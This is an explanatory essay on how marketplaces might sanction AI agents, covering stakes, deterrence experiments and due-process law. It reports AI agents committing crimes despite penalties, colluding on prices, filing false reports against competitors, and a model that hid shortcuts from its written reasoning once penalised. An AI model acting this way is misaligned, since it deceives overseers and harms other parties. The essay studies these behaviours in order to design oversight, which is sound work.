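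Suppose an agent earns a 6% fee on the business it handles and could steal 70% of a month's business. It values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Starting again afterward costs $500 and at first brings almost no new business. (The percentages come from the paper's numerical examples, and the $500 is invented.) If the agent handles $1,000 a month, it earns $60 a month in fees, which are worth $600 today. Stealing would bring in $700 minus the $500, so honesty pays better. If it handles $10,000 a month, honesty is worth $6,000 and stealing $6,500. Stealing pays better once the agent handles more than $5,000 a month, even though its record has only improved.

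A stake is money that the agent deposits and forfeits if it cheats. Suppose the agent must deposit 20% of its monthly business, and locking up that money costs it 3% of the deposit each month:

| Choice | Handling $1,000 a month | Handling $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest, no stake | $600 | $6,000 |
| Betray clients, no stake | $200 | $6,500 |
| Stay honest, 20% stake | $540 | $5,400 |
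| Betray clients, 20% stake | $0 | $4,500 |

With the stake, honesty pays better at both levels. But the stake costs the honest agent up to $600 in today's money, and Gatta and colleagues find that larger stakes also lead honest agents to put less effort into quality. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent that handles a lot of business, although under the paper's main assumptions this never leads an honest agent to cheat.

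Whether the agent cheats in this model depends heavily on how much it values future income. If a dollar next month were worth 95 cents instead of 90, staying honest at the higher volume without a stake would be worth $12,000, and the agent would have no reason to cheat. An operator who expects to replace an agent within a few months values future income less than that. The model also assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat cares about losing future fees, but a hijacker or a malfunctioning agent may not.

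A stake can also replace some of the suspicion that newcomers face. In the earlier example, a fraud brought in $400, so a refundable deposit of slightly more than $400 would remove the gain. At 3% a month, the deposit would cost an honest newcomer about $12 a month instead of $80. Some small firms couldn't afford it, but more could probably afford it than a nonrefundable $400 fee.

In most of Gatta and colleagues' simulations, agents had less reason to cheat if cheating would erase their whole reputation than if they would keep part of it. A score that averages ratings lets an agent keep nearly all of its reputation. If an agent with 500 ratings averaging 98 robs a client, who then rates it zero, its average falls only to 97.8. A marketplace that has verified the theft could instead erase the agent's whole record.

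Somebody also has to decide when an agent forfeits its stake. If a complaint were enough, a dishonest client could extort money from the agent by threatening to complain. A marketplace that relies on stakes therefore needs a way to verify violations, even if it uses a score for everything else.

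## Do AI agents and their operators respond to sanctions?

A penalty, such as losing a deposit, deters cheating only if whoever decides whether to cheat cares about the penalty. Containment doesn't depend on this, because it removes the ability to do harm. A platform therefore needs to know how agents and operators react to penalties before it chooses what should trigger them. Three research groups published experiments in 2026 that give a partial answer.

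### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a self-interested actor if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

Here *p* is the probability that misconduct leads to a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs the actor, and *G* is what the actor gains by misbehaving. Suppose the small firm saves $300 a month by letting its purchasing agent ignore the spending limit. The marketplace notices 40% of the time, and a suspension costs the firm $500. The expected loss is $200, so ignoring the limit pays. To deter the firm, the marketplace would have to notice 60% of the time or impose a penalty that costs $750.

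The condition assumes that the actor knows what is prohibited, so deterrence suits sanctions for verified violations of published rules.

Containment needs good prediction instead, because the marketplace has to identify a hijacked agent before it sends fake invoices. A risk score that predicts well suits this purpose. But a published score can also deter, because operators can learn to avoid whatever raises it. And an agent that has broken its limit three times this week will probably do so again, so a verified violation can also be a good predictor.

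### The agent that received 54 of 57 sanctions

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated town of ten AI agents, modelled on Emergence World. In that earlier simulation, a town of ten agents running on Grok, xAI's language model, turned violent and lost all ten within four days. The new agents also ran on a Grok model, and each had its own written profile. They had 39 tools for actions such as talking, working and voting. Four were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Punching and intimidating earned an agent Influence, a score that set its pay.

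In the most complete test of deterrence, a victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town, and the software sanctioned the offender as soon as a report was proven. In five runs, the chance of proof matched the clearance rate for that type of crime in the Australian state of New South Wales. For intimidation, for example, it was 48.6%. In another five runs, the software kept a signed record of every action, so it could prove every accurate report. Each run lasted two simulated days.

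One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime on their next turn, within one simulated hour. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after all but eight of the 57 sanctions, and seven of those eight came just before the run ended.

Anchor's profile included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's instructions than on the consequences it faces.

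But offenders could also expect a net gain in Influence. Intimidating someone earned 80 Influence, and a proven report took away 210. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss per crime was about 69 even when proof was certain, and about 34 when it depended on witnesses. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report at least 38% of crimes for the expected loss to match the gain. An agent that acted only to maximize its Influence might therefore have carried on as Anchor did. To find out which explanation matters more, researchers could run the town again with a larger penalty, and separately with a different profile for Anchor.

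The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the runs that relied on witnesses and 11 in the runs with a signed record. More certain punishment may have deterred them, but the prompts also differed. Agents in the signed-record runs read that a reported crime "is always proven", while those in the witness runs read only that it "may be proven". With five runs of each kind, chance could also explain much of the difference.

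Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Such retaliation could discourage reporting and so lower *p*. Idowu and colleagues suggest encouraging reports of collusion by giving immunity to the first colluding agent to report it and less immunity to later ones, as competition authorities do with companies. Each colluding agent would then risk its partner reporting first.

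Containment worked much better in the town. In a separate experiment, the software refused every call to the four crime tools. No crimes took place in five runs, and Anchor made 36 of the 37 refused attempts. This approach required only a list of harmful tools, not a prediction about which agent was dangerous. A marketplace can't fully copy it, because honest firms and fraudsters use the same tool to message suppliers. A list also has to cover other harmful actions that agents could switch to. In one run with a cap on each type of crime, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching.

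All these results come from one model, and most come from one offender. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol they tested, although they registered their plans in advance and published all their data.

### Fines that reduced collusion

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that penalties could have a large effect. They had two AI agents run competing firms that sold the same two products. Every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could keep prices high by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits.

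The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules and graded the result from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe):

| Rules | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Public rules with penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

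The written ban made little difference to collusion overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. A clear prohibition is evidently not enough if agents face no consequences for ignoring it.

Under the rules with penalties, a program checked market figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. An offending firm received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, and could eventually be suspended. Good conduct earned credits that reduced its fines. The penalties were large compared with the gain from collusion, since a 100% fine left a firm with no profit from that round. The program was also likely to detect collusion because it had access to every firm's output.

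The threat of sanctions alone rarely deterred the agents. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It acted when two firms' output crossed set thresholds, without establishing that they had agreed to collude. In that respect, it resembled a published risk score more than an adjudicator. Deterrence may therefore depend less on a formal finding than on whether the actor can tell what to stop doing.

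It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, each agent also read a notice with its current status and advice on how to recover, such as "Diversify across commodities". No group received this advice without the fines, so the repeated, specific instructions could account for some of the effect. The program also detected collusion using some of the same measures that the researchers used to evaluate the results. An agent could score better on these measures by spreading its output across both products while still producing too little of each. Average profits did fall by 16%, but the fines would have contributed to that.

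### Why one penalty worked and the other didn't

A sanction can influence a language-model agent's choices only if the agent can read it, still has that information when it next acts, and has a goal that the sanction makes harder to achieve. The agents in the simulated market met all three conditions. They saw their status every round, kept notes between rounds, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit, which the fines reduced.

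Anchor could read its sanctions too. Forgetting probably doesn't explain its behavior, since it usually committed another crime on the next turn. The remaining differences are its goal and the size of the penalty. Anchor was instructed to create conflict, which the sanctions did nothing to prevent, and the Influence it lost was too little to make crime unprofitable.

The small firm's purchasing agent might instead fail to respond because it doesn't remember the sanction, since many agents keep no memory between sessions. The marketplace could fix this by including the agent's current status in every reply to the agent, much like the notices in the market experiment. But that wouldn't help if a thief had given the agent new instructions, because the thief doesn't care whether the firm's account survives. It also might not help with a faulty agent, which could read the warning, try to comply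 and still misread currencies. In both cases, the marketplace would have to rely on containment.

Some simpler AI systems respond to sanctions because the sanctions directly change what they learn. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with pricing programs that learned by trial and error. When the researchers added a penalty for above-average prices to the signal the programs learned from, collusion dropped sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. A language model, by contrast, usually stays the same while an agent is using it, so a sanction has to reach the agent as text.

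### False reports by AI agents

Agents can use reports against competitors if those reports lead to sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulations, where agents sold products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished in a shared lake. Each simulation had published rules, and agents could report one another for breaking them.

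Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. The researchers instructed some of these to win at all costs and, in the most extreme prompt, to use reports as a weapon. The others had no such instruction but ran on a Qwen3-Next-80B model that the researchers had first trained on unrelated material such as insecure code and harmful medical advice.

The simplest system removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot contests, it removed good agents almost as fast as the specially trained bad ones. The bad agents filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately. This makes sense because a seller benefits from removing any competitor, while a fishing company benefits most from removing those that overfish.

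Ye and Steinhardt then compared four alternatives. The first had a small AI model check each report before removing any agent. The second also removed any agent whose report failed the check. The other two gave each reporter a reliability score and checked an accusation only when its reporters' combined scores were high enough.

A new reporter's reliability is 2/3. After *v* valid reports and *f* false ones, it is:

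(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

An agent can exploit this formula by mixing valid reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reliability is still 52%. The final system therefore penalizes each false report more than the last, by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the overall severity. If *k* is 3, the same agent's reliability drops to 7%. With that *k*, one false report cuts a new agent's reliability from 2/3 to 1/3, and six valid reports restore it.

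The table shows how well each system distinguished rule-breakers from compliant agents. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| What the system does with a report | Chatbots, specially trained bad agents | Chatbots, bad agents told to abuse reports | Worst result in 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
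| Checks it first | 1.89 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Checks it and removes false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| Weighs it by the reporter's reliability | 1.41 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| The same, with escalating penalties | 2.39 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that lied constantly. Against the specially trained agents, it did worse than chance, because it punished a good agent's honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying. The escalating system scored best in four of the 12 tests and second best in seven, so it's a sensible choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

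But the escalating formula would also silence honest reporters over a longer period. With *k* at 3, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a reliability of 68% after 100 reports, 54% after 200 and 20% after 1,000. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too short for this to become a serious problem. A marketplace that runs for years would need to let old mistakes expire.

Half the agents in these tests were bad. With a more realistic, lower proportion of bad agents, a much larger share of the removals would be wrongful. Because the penalty was removal, the results show which agents each system removed from the simulation, but not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better.

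### Penalising what an agent discloses

An agent can also provide evidence against itself, since many models write out their reasoning before they act. The purchasing agent might write that it will split a $6,200 order in two to stay under the $5,000 limit. The marketplace might be tempted to raise the agent's risk score whenever it finds a sentence like that.

Google's experience suggests that sanctions could backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google gives this as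 an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A platform shouldn't penalise an agent for disclosing a problem, or treat silence as evidence of good conduct. It can use the disclosure as a reason to check the order log, then base any sanction on the order itself. In some cases, developers may also be able to train on written reasoning without making it much harder to understand. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's alignment team has developed a framework for identifying those cases.

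Training also differs from sanctioning an agent already in use, because a training penalty changes the model itself over many rounds of adjustment. If the marketplace lowers the purchasing agent's spending limit, the underlying model stays the same, so the agent won't gradually learn to hide its reasoning. But the firm might tell it to write less, and a developer could later train a new model on records of which agents were sanctioned. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly propose using the warnings and fines from their simulated market as a training signal. Because their program evaluates output instead of words, a model trained this way would have little reason to hide its reasoning, but it might learn to collude just below the thresholds.

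### Deterring the operator

An operator can usually understand a sanction, remember it and lose money because of it, and it also chooses the agent's model, prompt and permissions. An operator that expects a costly suspension can delete an instruction to get stock "whatever it takes", switch to a more reliable model or set a hard spending cap in the payment software. These changes can work even if the agent doesn't understand the penalty.

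The simulated town shows how much a prompt can matter. Anchor used the same model as the other nine agents, yet it committed 86% of the crimes in the main deterrence test. An operator facing a fine for each of those crimes could easily have rewritten Anchor's profile, which the other residents had no control over. Hyland-Wood and colleagues similarly argue that courts, contracts and liability can still influence the organisations behind agents, even if punishing the agents fails.

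But operators don't control everything their agents do. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions can unfairly penalise organisations for behaviour that emerged without anyone programming it. The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations are an example, since a firm that bought access to a model with that hidden tendency would have had little reason to expect it. The firm would know after one warning, which is a good argument for starting with a light penalty. Harsh penalties can also make firms so cautious that they stop their agents from doing harmless, useful work.

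Deterring operators is hardest when the operator also runs the platform and judges the complaints. Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated this by dividing the town's agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the town. The host's cheating was scripted, not chosen by its agents. The host let its agents commit 71 crimes, deleted the evidence, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld 55 false reports against the other organisations' agents. Those agents kept filing complaints, but did not retaliate or propose removing any of the host's agents. When every organisation kept its own copy of the record, and the others had to approve each action and confirm each report, the same cheating led to no crimes or wrongful sanctions. A marketplace that also sells through its own agents would have a similar conflict of interest, so the firms that trade there would have good reason to keep their own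 logs.

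## What notice, reasons and appeal are owed, and to whom?

A firm can use its own log to show that a sanction was a mistake only if the marketplace tells the firm about the sanction, explains it, and has someone with the power to lift it consider the firm's reply. American lawyers call these protections due process. The Constitution requires governments to provide them, but a private platform owes mainly what it has promised in its terms, plus whatever a few specific laws require.

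### Who has a claim

The operator usually has the strongest claim, because it loses business and knows most about what the agent was doing. The small firm with the purchasing agent is both the operator and the only user, but the two are often separate. Suppose a software company runs purchasing agents for 200 shops, and the marketplace suspends the company's account after one agent sends fake invoices. The other 199 shops lose their agents too. A hearing would do little for them, since they know nothing about the invoices. They need a warning, a list of their pending orders and a way to keep buying by hand.

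A supplier that paid one of those invoices, by contrast, wants to know what happened, get its money back and object if the marketplace decides to do nothing. Due process law mostly protects whoever loses something through an official decision, so it offers this supplier little. Similarly, the Philadelphia police had to wait for Anthropic to tell them about Claude's false homicide tip.

None of the laws discussed below gives the agent a right to a hearing. Telling the agent why it lost access can still be useful, because it may then stop repeating the request, but the operator must also receive the explanation.

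### Governments and private platforms

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court said that due process limits "governmental decisions" that take away a person's liberty or property. The California DMV therefore has to respect due process when it restricts Waymo's permits. The marketplace does not have to, even if the small firm has nowhere else to buy its inventory.

*Big Data and Due Process* argues that people whom companies judge privately, and often secretly, should have rights similar to those they have against the government. This is most convincing when a platform has few competitors, because a firm that loses access can't easily go elsewhere. The main objection is that the cost of holding a hearing for every flag might lead a marketplace to stop looking for fraud, or to stop admitting small firms' agents at all.

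A platform can learn from the court cases without being bound by them. Judges have had to decide, as a marketplace must, how much checking should come before a restriction and how much can wait until afterwards.

### The balance in Mathews v. Eldridge

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency reviewed a questionnaire and some medical reports, and wrote to tell him that his disability seemed to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped the benefits anyway. He could have had a hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first. The Supreme Court had decided in 1970 that people on welfare were entitled to a hearing before their benefits were stopped.

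To decide how much process somebody is due, the Court weighed three factors:

- The private interest at stake.
- The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
- The government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need, so the Court thought a mistaken cutoff would usually do less damage, and anyone who won later would receive back pay. The agency's decisions also rested mostly on medical evidence, which doctors can put in writing. Before the cutoff, the agency gave its reasons, let the recipient's representative see the whole file and accepted a written reply. The Court considered this enough, though it acknowledged that a final decision could take more than a year.

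The two sides also argued about how often the agency's decisions were wrong. They put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on what they counted. The high figure covered only people who had appealed after a first reconsideration, and the low one was an overall rate that left out mistakes corrected at that earlier stage. A marketplace's figures could be just as confusing. If it restricted 1,000 agents, 60 operators appealed and 30 won, it could report that 50% of appeals succeeded or that it reversed 3% of restrictions. Neither figure is the error rate, because some of the 940 operators who didn't appeal may have had a good case.

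For the purchasing agent, the three factors favour different procedures for different sanctions. Suppose phoning the firm's owner costs the marketplace $10 per case and prevents 10 mistaken sanctions per 100 cases, while a full hearing costs $400 and prevents 15. If a mistaken suspension costs the firm $500, as in the earlier examples, the call prevents an average loss of $50 and the hearing $75, so only the call is worth its cost. A mistaken ban costs the firm $40,000, so the call prevents an average loss of $4,000 and the hearing $6,000. The hearing is then worth holding, because it prevents $2,000 more in losses for an extra $390.

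Real cases are less clear-cut, and the Court said that financial cost alone isn't decisive. A firm also has an interest in hearing the case against it, which can't be measured by the orders it loses.

Under the second factor, a restriction based on odd behavior may call for more conversation with the owner than one based on a clear breach, which is awkward because platforms adopt risk scores largely to avoid such conversations. An order above the spending limit is like a medical report, since a log can establish most of the facts and a written reply will usually be enough. Whether 900 messages were fraud or a search for quotes depends much more on the owner's explanation and whether the reviewer believes it, and the Court thought spoken evidence was more valuable in cases of that kind.

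### Suspension before a hearing

If a marketplace waits for the owner's explanation before acting, a hijacker could have several more hours. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when a state may suspend someone before holding a hearing.

Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York. In June 1976, one of them, Be Alert, finished second in a race, and a urine test found a drug. Barchi said he was innocent and passed two lie-detector tests, but the state racing board suspended his licence for 15 days. Its rules presumed that the trainer of a drugged horse had either given it the drug or failed to guard it properly, unless the trainer could show otherwise.

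The Court allowed the state to suspend the trainer before a full hearing. The state needed only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had drugged the horse and that the trainer was at least negligent. An expert's test result and the presumption that the trainer was responsible met that standard, even though nobody had yet challenged the expert.

But the Court found the process after the suspension unconstitutional. New York law set no deadline for the hearing and gave the board up to 30 days afterwards to decide. Barchi could easily have served all 15 days before the state had to prove its case. The Court reasoned that once a suspension begins, the trainer urgently needs an answer and the state has little reason to delay.

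Four of the nine justices added, in a separate opinion in *Barry v. Barchi*, that even a short suspension can do permanent damage, because a trainer's clients may leave and never come back. A purchasing agent's firm could likewise lose a shop it supplies if the shop finds another source during the suspension, and paying the firm for lost orders wouldn't bring the shop back.

The trainer and the horse are a good comparison for an operator and an agent. A marketplace could presume that an operator is responsible for its agent's fake invoices, restrict the agent at once, and then let the operator show that it had protected its passwords and set a sensible spending cap. The marketplace then wouldn't have to work out who was at fault while the invoices were still going out.

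However, the racing board had a laboratory result that pointed to a specific offence. A flag from a risk score is usually weaker evidence. The 15% chance of harm in the earlier example was enough for a two-hour hold, but *Barry v. Barchi* gives much less support for a 15-day suspension based on that chance.

How soon a hearing must follow depends on how long the restriction lasts. California's 21-day deadline seems reasonable for Waymo, whose freeway restriction has no end date. Under the same deadline, a 15-day suspension could end before the hearing, which would repeat the mistake in New York.

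### The case for technological due process

Hearings are also less useful if nobody can work out how the decision was made. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes this problem in software that American states used to manage public benefits. Colorado's system illegally imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients. It also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Programmers had in effect written new rules while translating the old ones into code, without the public consultation that new rules normally require.

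Colorado's software did not keep an audit trail, which is a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. A patient who lost coverage could attend a hearing and still be unable to show where the error was. The official running the hearing might also assume the computer was right, a tendency known as automation bias.

Citron wants agencies to build audit trails into their systems and train hearing officers about automation bias. Officers who rely on a computer's finding should have to explain in detail why. Before launching a system, and whenever policies change, agencies should test it on hypothetical cases designed by independent experts. Citron would also have agencies publish the source code in most cases and leave any decision that requires discretion to people.

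For the purchasing agent, an audit trail would list each signal that changed the score, the score before and after each change, and the version of the formula in use that day. Designing the trail costs money, but running it costs little. A reviewer who upheld the restriction would have to write down which entries justified it, which is harder to do carelessly than clicking "confirm".

Citron also criticises the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* for undervaluing appeals that expose a fault in the software. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to find out why the marketplace's score wrongly suspended the small firm. That is far more than the $500 the firm lost, but if the same fault would suspend 1,000 such firms, finding it would save $500,000. The marketplace should therefore pay for some investigations that no single case could justify, and then recheck everyone else the fault affected.

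Citron was writing about software that applied written rules. Many modern scores instead come from models that have learned patterns from past cases. Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that people need to know about the data such a model learned from, as well as its variables and weights. For example, a model trained mostly on agents that buy office supplies might score a florist's rush before Valentine's Day as fraud, and the florist couldn't find out why from the weights alone.

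### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extend the argument to private companies that score people, with credit bureaus as their main example. They object that secret scores can be arbitrary or hide discrimination, and that people with low scores have no good way to challenge them. At a minimum, they want people to receive notice and a chance to contest scores that affect important opportunities such as jobs, credit and housing. If a company insists on keeping its formula secret, neutral experts could examine it in confidence.

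They also suggest letting people test how changes would affect their score. The small firm could ask what its agent's score would be if it sent 300 messages instead of 900, or spread them over a week. This would probably help the owner more than a page of weights would.

Telling an operator what triggered a restriction would also help a fraudster. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes how people respond once they know what a decision-maker looks for. One set of American police guidelines told officers to treat a single key on the ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener as signs that a driver was carrying drugs over a long distance. A smuggler who learns this can add some keys and clean the car. Similarly, a fraudster who learns that 900 messages triggered a restriction can send 90 from each of ten accounts.

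Designers can respond to gaming by collecting more data, changing the formula often, using inputs that are hard to alter, or keeping the formula secret. Most of these moves also make an honest operator's appeal harder. American police can't rely much on secrecy, because they have to explain why they suspected someone. Bambauer and Zarsky add that gaming takes time and money, so it tends to favour people who have more of both. For example, a large operator could hire a consultant to improve its score, while a small one loses access.

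Bambauer and Zarsky think lawmakers should decide openly how much accuracy to give up for other values, such as people's control over how others judge them. They don't conclude that secrecy is better. Van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, would go much further and treat gaming as a legitimate way to contest decisions about insurance, health and welfare. Gaming is easier to accept from somebody fighting a wrongful welfare decision than from a purchasing agent whose suppliers would bear the losses.

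Citron and Pasquale answer that the signals in a credit score are expensive to fake, though they concede that some would lose their value if everyone knew about them. Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) argues more generally that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of gaming. Disclosure does harm only if the signal is loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about, people can change the signal, and the change leads to worse decisions. If a firm installs a spending cap because the score rewards one, the first condition is barely met and the third is not met at all.

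AI agents weaken part of this argument. Cofone and Strandburg point out that people usually have to change their behavior to change their data, which is often difficult, but for an agent this can take almost no effort. The Kenyan experiment suggested, though, that a platform can risk disclosing more if it gives little weight to signals that are easily faked.

Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose the marketplace restricts any agent that sends more than a certain number of messages a day, and the secret number is between 1 and 1,024. A fraudster can repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range, see whether the account loses access, and rule out half the possibilities. Ten tests reveal the exact number, even if the marketplace never gives a reason. Adding some randomness or making new accounts expensive would slow the fraudster down. Without such measures, secrecy mainly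 keeps the number from honest firms, which won't sacrifice accounts to discover it.

Cofone and Strandburg also stress that disclosure can be partial. The marketplace could withhold the formula but tell the firm exactly which of its agent's actions lowered the score. A fraudster would learn something from this, but much less than from a tool that scores any hypothetical day of activity on request. The marketplace could limit that tool to firms with a verified identity and a long record.

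### The Houston teachers

A federal court in Texas had to decide what happens when an employer relies on a score it can't explain. Education Week (2017) reports that from 2011 to 2016, Houston's school district based a large part of its teachers' evaluations on how much their students' test results had improved. A private company, the SAS Institute, calculated the scores with a formula it kept secret even from the district. Teachers could lose their jobs because of their scores. According to Courthouse News, the district announced in 2012 that it aimed to fire 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective.

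The teachers' union sued in 2014. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the case as a conflict between a company's understandable wish to protect its formula and the due process owed to public employees. The judge, Stephen Smith, observed that a score could be wrong for many reasons, including data-entry mistakes and faulty code, according to a report copied in the AI Incident Database. Because teachers couldn't check the calculation, they couldn't find out whether such an error had lowered their score. Smith refused to dismiss their due process claim. He added that the district didn't have to publish the formula to remedy the problem, since it could stop using secret scores for such decisions.

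The district settled in October 2017, before the case reached a final judgment. According to the AFT, the national union, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel that included teachers to discuss evaluations, and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The ruling therefore shows that one judge thought the teachers' case was strong enough to go to trial, and other courts don't have to follow it.

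If a city suspended a contractor's AI agent because of a secret risk score bought from a vendor, and the contractor had a legal right to access, the city probably couldn't defend itself by saying that only the vendor knew how the score worked. A private marketplace could use that defense unless its own terms or a statute required more.

### Credit law in the United States

American credit law has the best-known statutory duties to explain a score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must say so and name the credit bureau. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must delete or correct what it can't verify. The Act also entitles people to see the main factors that lowered their score, usually up to four. The FTC's study of credit reports showed that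 many people find errors that a bureau then corrects.

This law protects individuals, so it wouldn't help an incorporated firm whose agent had lost access. It covers reports that one company supplies to another, not a score that the marketplace calculates from its own logs for its own use. It might apply if a business sold banks scores on individuals' AI assistants and the banks used those scores to decide who could open an account.

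The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does protect businesses. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, at least when the applicant asks, and the regulations say that failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a specific enough reason. But the Act applies only to credit. If the marketplace lets the small firm pay for orders a month later, then withdraws that arrangement because of the agent's score, the firm could ask why. The Act doesn't cover a limit on how much of the firm's own money the agent can spend.

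### Data protection in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions, in credit and elsewhere, that a company makes entirely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

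In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored a person whom a lender then refused, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision. A vendor that sells risk scores for AI agents therefore couldn't avoid Article 22 just by leaving the final decision to its customers.

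In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the process had actually used their data, not just a complicated formula. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Citron and Pasquale suggested. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

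Whether either case applies to a restriction on an AI agent depends on who operates the agent. The GDPR protects living people, so an incorporated firm can't use these rights for itself. A sole trader probably could, because records of the agent's orders are also records of what the trader buys. Someone whose personal shopping assistant lost access to an important service probably could too, if the effect on them was serious enough. Two identical agents could therefore lose access for the same reason, and only one of their operators would be entitled to an explanation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions in contracts easier to justify.

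### Platform law in the European Union

The Digital Services Act protects companies as well as people. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. Before suspending anyone, the platform must consider how many such items the user posted, what share of the user's activity they made up, how serious they were and, if possible, what the user intended. Platforms must likewise suspend the handling of complaints from people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones.

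This approach imposes sanctions after verified violations, and it includes a violation count and a warning. It would apply to a firm whose AI agent kept listing counterfeit goods, and to an operator whose agent filed false reports against competitors. It wouldn't require the marketplace to act on one $6,200 order or a burst of lawful messages.

Article 23 sets out when a platform must suspend a user, but platforms can also suspend users for breaking the platform's terms. If they do so because of something the user posted or sent, other articles require a statement of reasons, which must mention any use of automated tools. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months and can't let software alone decide them. People who reported the content can complain too, so this is one of the few laws that would help the supplier who wants the marketplace to act. But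 these duties apply when the platform objects to content. If the marketplace restricts an agent because its login times raised its risk score, it could argue that it owes no statement of reasons.

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger protections, but only to people who work through platforms, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

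Neither an AI agent nor the company that runs it is a worker under the directive. But if a courier uses an AI assistant to accept deliveries, and the platform suspends the courier's account because the assistant accepts jobs suspiciously fast, the courier should have these rights, since the suspension affects a person's account and livelihood. If the platform blocked only the assistant and let the courier keep accepting jobs by hand, the answer would be less clear, because the courier would have to argue that losing the assistant was about as harmful as losing the account.

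### What an operator can contest

A right to appeal is worth more if the operator can prove the decision wrong. Under each trigger, the small firm would be arguing about different things:

| Question | After a verified violation | After a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Did the agent place a $6,200 order? | Did the agent send 900 messages, or did the software count some twice? |
| Who did it? | Did a thief use the agent's credentials? | Did some of the signals come from another agent or user? |
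| What counts against the firm? | Was the limit $5,000, and had the marketplace allowed an exception? | Why does a burst of messages lower the score so much? |
| What should follow? | Does this breach deserve a month's suspension? | How likely is an agent with this score to cause harm? |

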